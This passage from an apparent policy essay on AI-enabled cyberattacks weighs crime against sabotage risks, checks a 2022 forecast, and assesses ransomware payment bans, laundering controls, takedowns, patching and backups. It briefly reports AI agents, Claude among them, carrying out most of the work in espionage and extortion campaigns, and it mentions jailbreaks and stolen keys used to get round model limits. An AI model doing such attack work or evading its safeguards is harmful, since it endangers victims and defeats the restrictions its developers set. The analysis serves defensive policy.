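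The cost estimates have other weaknesses. Rodriguez and colleagues picked the 13 attacks for their exceptional impact, so the shares may not apply to an ordinary extortion case. They priced labour at $500,000 a year, while Conti's best-paid coders earned about $120,000. Murray and colleagues also object that some of the seven attack types, such as phishing, are single steps in a longer attack.

The framework's biggest gap for predicting crime is that it covers only costs. If AI halved the cost of repeating Stuxnet, that would be a large change under the framework, but a thief would still gain nothing from breaking centrifuges. The framework is more informative about state attackers, who already have a reason to carry out such attacks and may choose between them based on cost.

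### Checking a forecast from 2022

Ranking threats by what AI will soon do requires a forecast, and one forecast is now old enough to check. In *The security threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks*, a report for the Finnish agency Traficom, Aksela, Marchal and colleagues (2022) predicted when attackers would start using AI for different purposes. Traficom published the report on 13 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out.

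| Use of AI | When they expected it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing and impersonation | By the end of 2024 | On time |
| Finding software flaws and automating campaigns such as phishing | 2025 to 2027 | On time |
| Attacks that AI coordinates and adapts | After 2027 | Early, in 2025 |
| Self-spreading worms that AI directs | Not "any time soon" | No well-documented case by late 2026 |

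The phishing forecast was fairly safe, because criminals had already used cloned voices by 2022. In early 2024, fraudsters took about $25 million from the engineering company Arup by faking colleagues on a video call. The forecast about software flaws was more impressive, and the 2026 surge came in the middle of the predicted period.

Aksela and colleagues' large error was about autonomy. They thought an autonomous attack would need an AI model inside the malware, running on the victim's computer, and models were far too big for that. Attackers instead ran agents on AI companies' servers and connected them to the victim's network. In November 2025, less than three years after the forecast, Anthropic described a campaign in which Claude did most of the operational work.

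Aksela and colleagues also expected states to use AI first and less skilled attackers to follow. But a criminal's extortion campaign using Claude Code became public three months before the Chinese espionage campaign did. States may have started earlier and hidden it better, so the prediction could still be right.

They listed lack of motivation as something that would hold back AI attacks, because attackers would have little reason to change while their usual methods still made money. Those methods still work, but criminals took up AI anyway because it saved them labour. Motive seems to be a better guide to whom people attack, and what they want from it, than to which tools they use.

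### A ranking that depends on one number

The following numbers are invented. Criminals carry out 10,000 attacks a year in a country, each costing the victim $50,000 on average. There is also a 1% chance each year of a sabotage attack that does $20 billion of damage. AI adds 20% to the losses from crime and doubles the chance of sabotage.

| | Crime | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss before AI | $500 million | $200 million |
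| Loss that AI adds | $100 million | $200 million |
| Expected yearly loss with AI | $600 million | $400 million |

Crime causes the largest total loss, but AI adds more loss through sabotage than through any other threat. A government should use total loss to divide up its whole security budget, and the loss an AI model adds to decide whether to restrict that model.

The ranking by added loss depends on the assumption that AI doubles the chance of sabotage. If AI raised the chance only from 1% to 1.5%, it would add $100 million, the same as for crime. With any smaller increase, crime would come first on both measures. The ranking would also reverse if AI increased losses from crime by 50%, or $250 million.

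Nobody has measured either figure well, and waiting for more data would help much more with crime than with sabotage. A country with a 1% yearly risk of a sabotage attack has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and at 2% the chance is still about 82%. Ten years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence about whether AI had doubled the risk. Expert opinion doesn't settle the ranking either, because the gap between the estimates of Murray and colleagues' human experts and those of Claude was far larger than the change needed to reverse it.

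The bigger threat is also not always the better target for spending. Suppose $10 million a year could prevent either 1% of the losses from crime or 5% of the expected losses from sabotage. Using the money against crime would save $6 million, less than it cost. Using it against sabotage would save $20 million on average, even though sabotage is the smaller threat by total loss.

### Observed crime or the worst outcome

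Some people would rank threats by the crime already happening, because its victims are real and investigators can count at least some of the losses. A bank that introduces a new check on transfers can find out within months whether fraud fell, and drop the check if it didn't. Fears about spectacular attacks have been a much less reliable guide. A government that had spent its security budget on preventing cyberterrorism after 2004 would have prepared for something that hardly happened, while ransomware grew into an industry.

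But the record of past crime leaves out most espionage and any access that state attackers have gained but not yet used. It also comes from a time when attackers had weaker tools. The attacks that disabled alarms at industrial sites in 2026 caused small losses compared with fraud, so a ranking by losses would have put them near the bottom until one of them caused an explosion.

The strongest argument for ranking threats by their worst outcome is that damage is so uneven across attacks. NotPetya did about as much damage as 12 years of ransom payments at the 2025 rate. If a few events cause most of the harm, preventing one of them could be worth more than years of work against ordinary crime. A society can also recover more easily from a thousand frauds than from a long power cut that kills people, and it can't learn to prevent disasters by trial and error.

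A ranking of threats has to account for likelihood, even when nobody knows what it is. People can always imagine a worse outcome, and a ranking by worst outcome alone would put an attack with a one-in-a-million chance above one with a 5% chance if the first would do slightly more damage.

One way to handle this is to calculate how likely a disaster would have to be for its expected yearly loss to equal that from crime. In the invented example, sabotage would match the $600 million lost to crime if its yearly chance were 3%. It is easier to argue about whether 3% is plausible than about whether sabotage is frightening. It seems sensible to base routine spending on observed crime and keep a separate budget for disasters whose required likelihood is plausible. Choosing between crime and disasters matters less for measures that work against both.

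### Matching measures to motives

Some countermeasures make attacks less profitable, while others make them less likely to succeed or less harmful. Measures that affect only profit do little to deter attackers who aren't motivated by money.

| Measure | Profit-driven attackers | Other attackers | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment bans | Fewer ransoms | Almost none | None yet in the UK |
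| Laundering controls | Less money to keep | Only states that steal for revenue | Unclear |
| Takedowns | Lost tools, partners and trust | Little if a government protects them | LockBit shrank, but more groups appeared |
| Added friction | Higher cost for every attempt | Little if they have one target and plenty of time | Mostly anecdotal |
| Limits on capable AI models | Delay | Delay, but less for states with their own models | Some refusals and bans, but also ways round them |
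| Faster patching | Fewer ways in | Fewer ways in | Hard to separate from other causes |
| Backups and manual controls | Less reason for victims to pay | Less damage from sabotage | Helps recovery, but no good total |

#### Payment bans

Britain's planned ban on ransom payments is the main test of this policy. On 3 December 2026, the government announced that it would ban payments by operators of critical infrastructure and by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and councils (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). Parliament still has to pass the ban as part of the National Security Bill. The government calls it the first of its kind, though North Carolina and Florida already bar public bodies from paying.

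The plan is weaker than earlier versions. Martin (2026) explains in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that officials had wanted every victim to report attacks. They also wanted victims outside the banned sectors to give notice before paying, so that the government could block payments that broke sanctions law. Now only medium and large organisations will have to report, within 72 hours of discovering an attack and again after 28 days, and they will disclose payments only after making them. Better reporting could still be valuable because existing ransom figures are incomplete.

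The government hopes that criminals will leave alone the sectors that are banned from paying. That requires criminals to know who is in those sectors, but the government won't publish a full list of critical infrastructure operators. Martin reports that a spokesperson did not respond when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay. Many attackers also take whatever access they can get. If a fifth of their victims could no longer pay, and those victims used to pay as often as the rest, the attackers would lose a fifth of their income but might keep attacking everyone.

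AI makes this problem worse. If one attempt in ten brought in $30,000 and each attempt cost $2,000, a ban that stopped a third of payments would leave the attacker with no profit. If AI cut the cost of an attempt to $500, the ban would have to stop five-sixths of payments to have the same effect. Payment rates have also fallen since 2019 without an obvious drop in attacks, though there might have been more attacks if victims had kept paying.

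A ban also has a downside for victims. A hospital that can't restore its systems would no longer be able to buy a decryption key, and patients may suffer while criminals work out that hospitals no longer pay. Ireland's health service took about four months to recover even with a free decryption tool. The Cabinet Office promises £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses with security, but most organisations under the ban aren't small or medium-sized businesses.

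#### Laundering controls and sanctions

Controls on laundering apply to every victim's payment, even in countries without a ban. Raising the price of laundering probably isn't enough. Murray and colleagues cite a fee of 1% to 3% for mixing services, so even doubling a 3% fee would cost a gang only an extra $30,000 on a $1 million ransom. Controls have to block or recover the money to make much difference. The shortage of money mules that held back bank-password thieves shows how well this can work.

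Checks at regulated exchanges are a promising countermeasure. Most of the identifiable money that reached Ryuk and Conti came from one US exchange and one other cluster of addresses, so checks at a few companies could have covered many payments. They could also affect North Korea, which needs to launder what it steals, but they would do nothing against a spy who only copies documents.

Sanctions already make some ransom payments illegal. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, according to the Cabinet Office. But Martin notes that British authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only in 2026. Victims may also not know who is behind the group demanding money.

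#### The LockBit takedown

Police from several countries seized LockBit's servers in February 2024. Figures that Murray and colleagues collected suggest that the group never recovered its former size. Before the takedown, it had about 190 affiliates and more than 2,500 victims over four years, or roughly 625 a year. In the first four months of 2025, it seems to have carried out about 110 attacks, a pace of 330 a year. One count put its share of all ransomware attacks in those months at 1.5%. The sources count attacks differently, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but LockBit's panel had only 75 users by then.

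The effect on ransomware as a whole is less clear. After the takedown, the number of groups that listed victims rose from 43 to 68, according to one count cited by Murray and colleagues. Some LockBit affiliates probably joined those groups or worked alone. Worldwide ransom payments fell between 2023 and 2024, possibly because smaller groups earned less, but victims were also becoming less willing to pay.

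Takedowns therefore seem to delay criminals and damage a group's brand, but the people behind it often continue elsewhere, as the Dyre crew did after 2015. AI could shorten the delay if agents help criminals rebuild their software and servers, though it would help them less with regaining affiliates' trust. The effects of arrests last longer, but police can't arrest a state's hackers while that state protects them.

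#### Friction

Small obstacles can matter a lot to someone who attacks many people. If a bank's extra check costs a fraudster $5 of labour per attempt, it adds $50,000 to the cost of 10,000 attempts, but a stalker with one target would lose only $5. AI guardrails similarly burden services that rely on jailbreaks, which have to keep finding new ones. But AI weakens obstacles that rely on tedious work, since agents can do tasks such as filling in forms. Checks that require a real person or a physical device should remain more effective.

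#### Access to capable models

Limits on who can use the most capable AI models apply regardless of motive, so a saboteur without access loses the model's help just as a thief does. Murray and colleagues suggest adding these limits to their formula as the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but they left that term out because jailbreaks still worked in 2025.

The limits are more likely to delay attackers than to stop them, both because attackers use stolen keys and because models that anyone can download have trailed the leading ones by about four to seven months. In the invented ranking example, AI adds $300 million a year to expected losses, so keeping a new model from all attackers for six months would still save about $150 million if that model caused the entire increase. Defenders with access to the model could use it during those months to find and fix flaws.

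#### Patching

Installing fixes faster also works against any attacker who exploits known flaws. Murray and colleagues cite a 2023 British government report that found criminals usually had a working exploit within a week of a fix's release. About 10% of devices could still lack the fix four months later.

If owners install a fix at a steady rate and 90% have it after four months, about 88% of machines are still unpatched after one week. If owners reached 90% in one month instead, only 59% would be unpatched after a week. But if AI let attackers write the exploit in a day, 93% of machines would still be unpatched at that point, even with the faster patching. Faster patching would still help, because the average machine would stay unpatched for about two weeks instead of nearly eight. It would also leave fewer machines for a worm like NotPetya to infect, although patching does nothing against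 a zero-day or a convincing phone call to the help desk.

#### Limiting the damage

Some attacks will succeed anyway, so organisations also need ways to keep working and recover. Backups that an intruder can't reach help against both extortion and software that wipes data. Murray and colleagues cite a survey in which 34% of UK businesses kept a backup physically separate from the internet. Power stations and water plants can keep manual controls and mechanical safety devices that no software can override. These would help against state attackers, hacktivists, criminals who hit the wrong system by accident, and ordinary equipment faults.

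Backups don't help when the attacker wants to read or publish the data. A political party can protect its members better by deleting records it no longer needs and encrypting the rest. Few organisations seem to do this. According to a figure cited by Murray and colleagues, 17% of small businesses encrypt their data. An intruder who has taken over an account with permission to read the files can get past encryption, but can't steal deleted records from the party.
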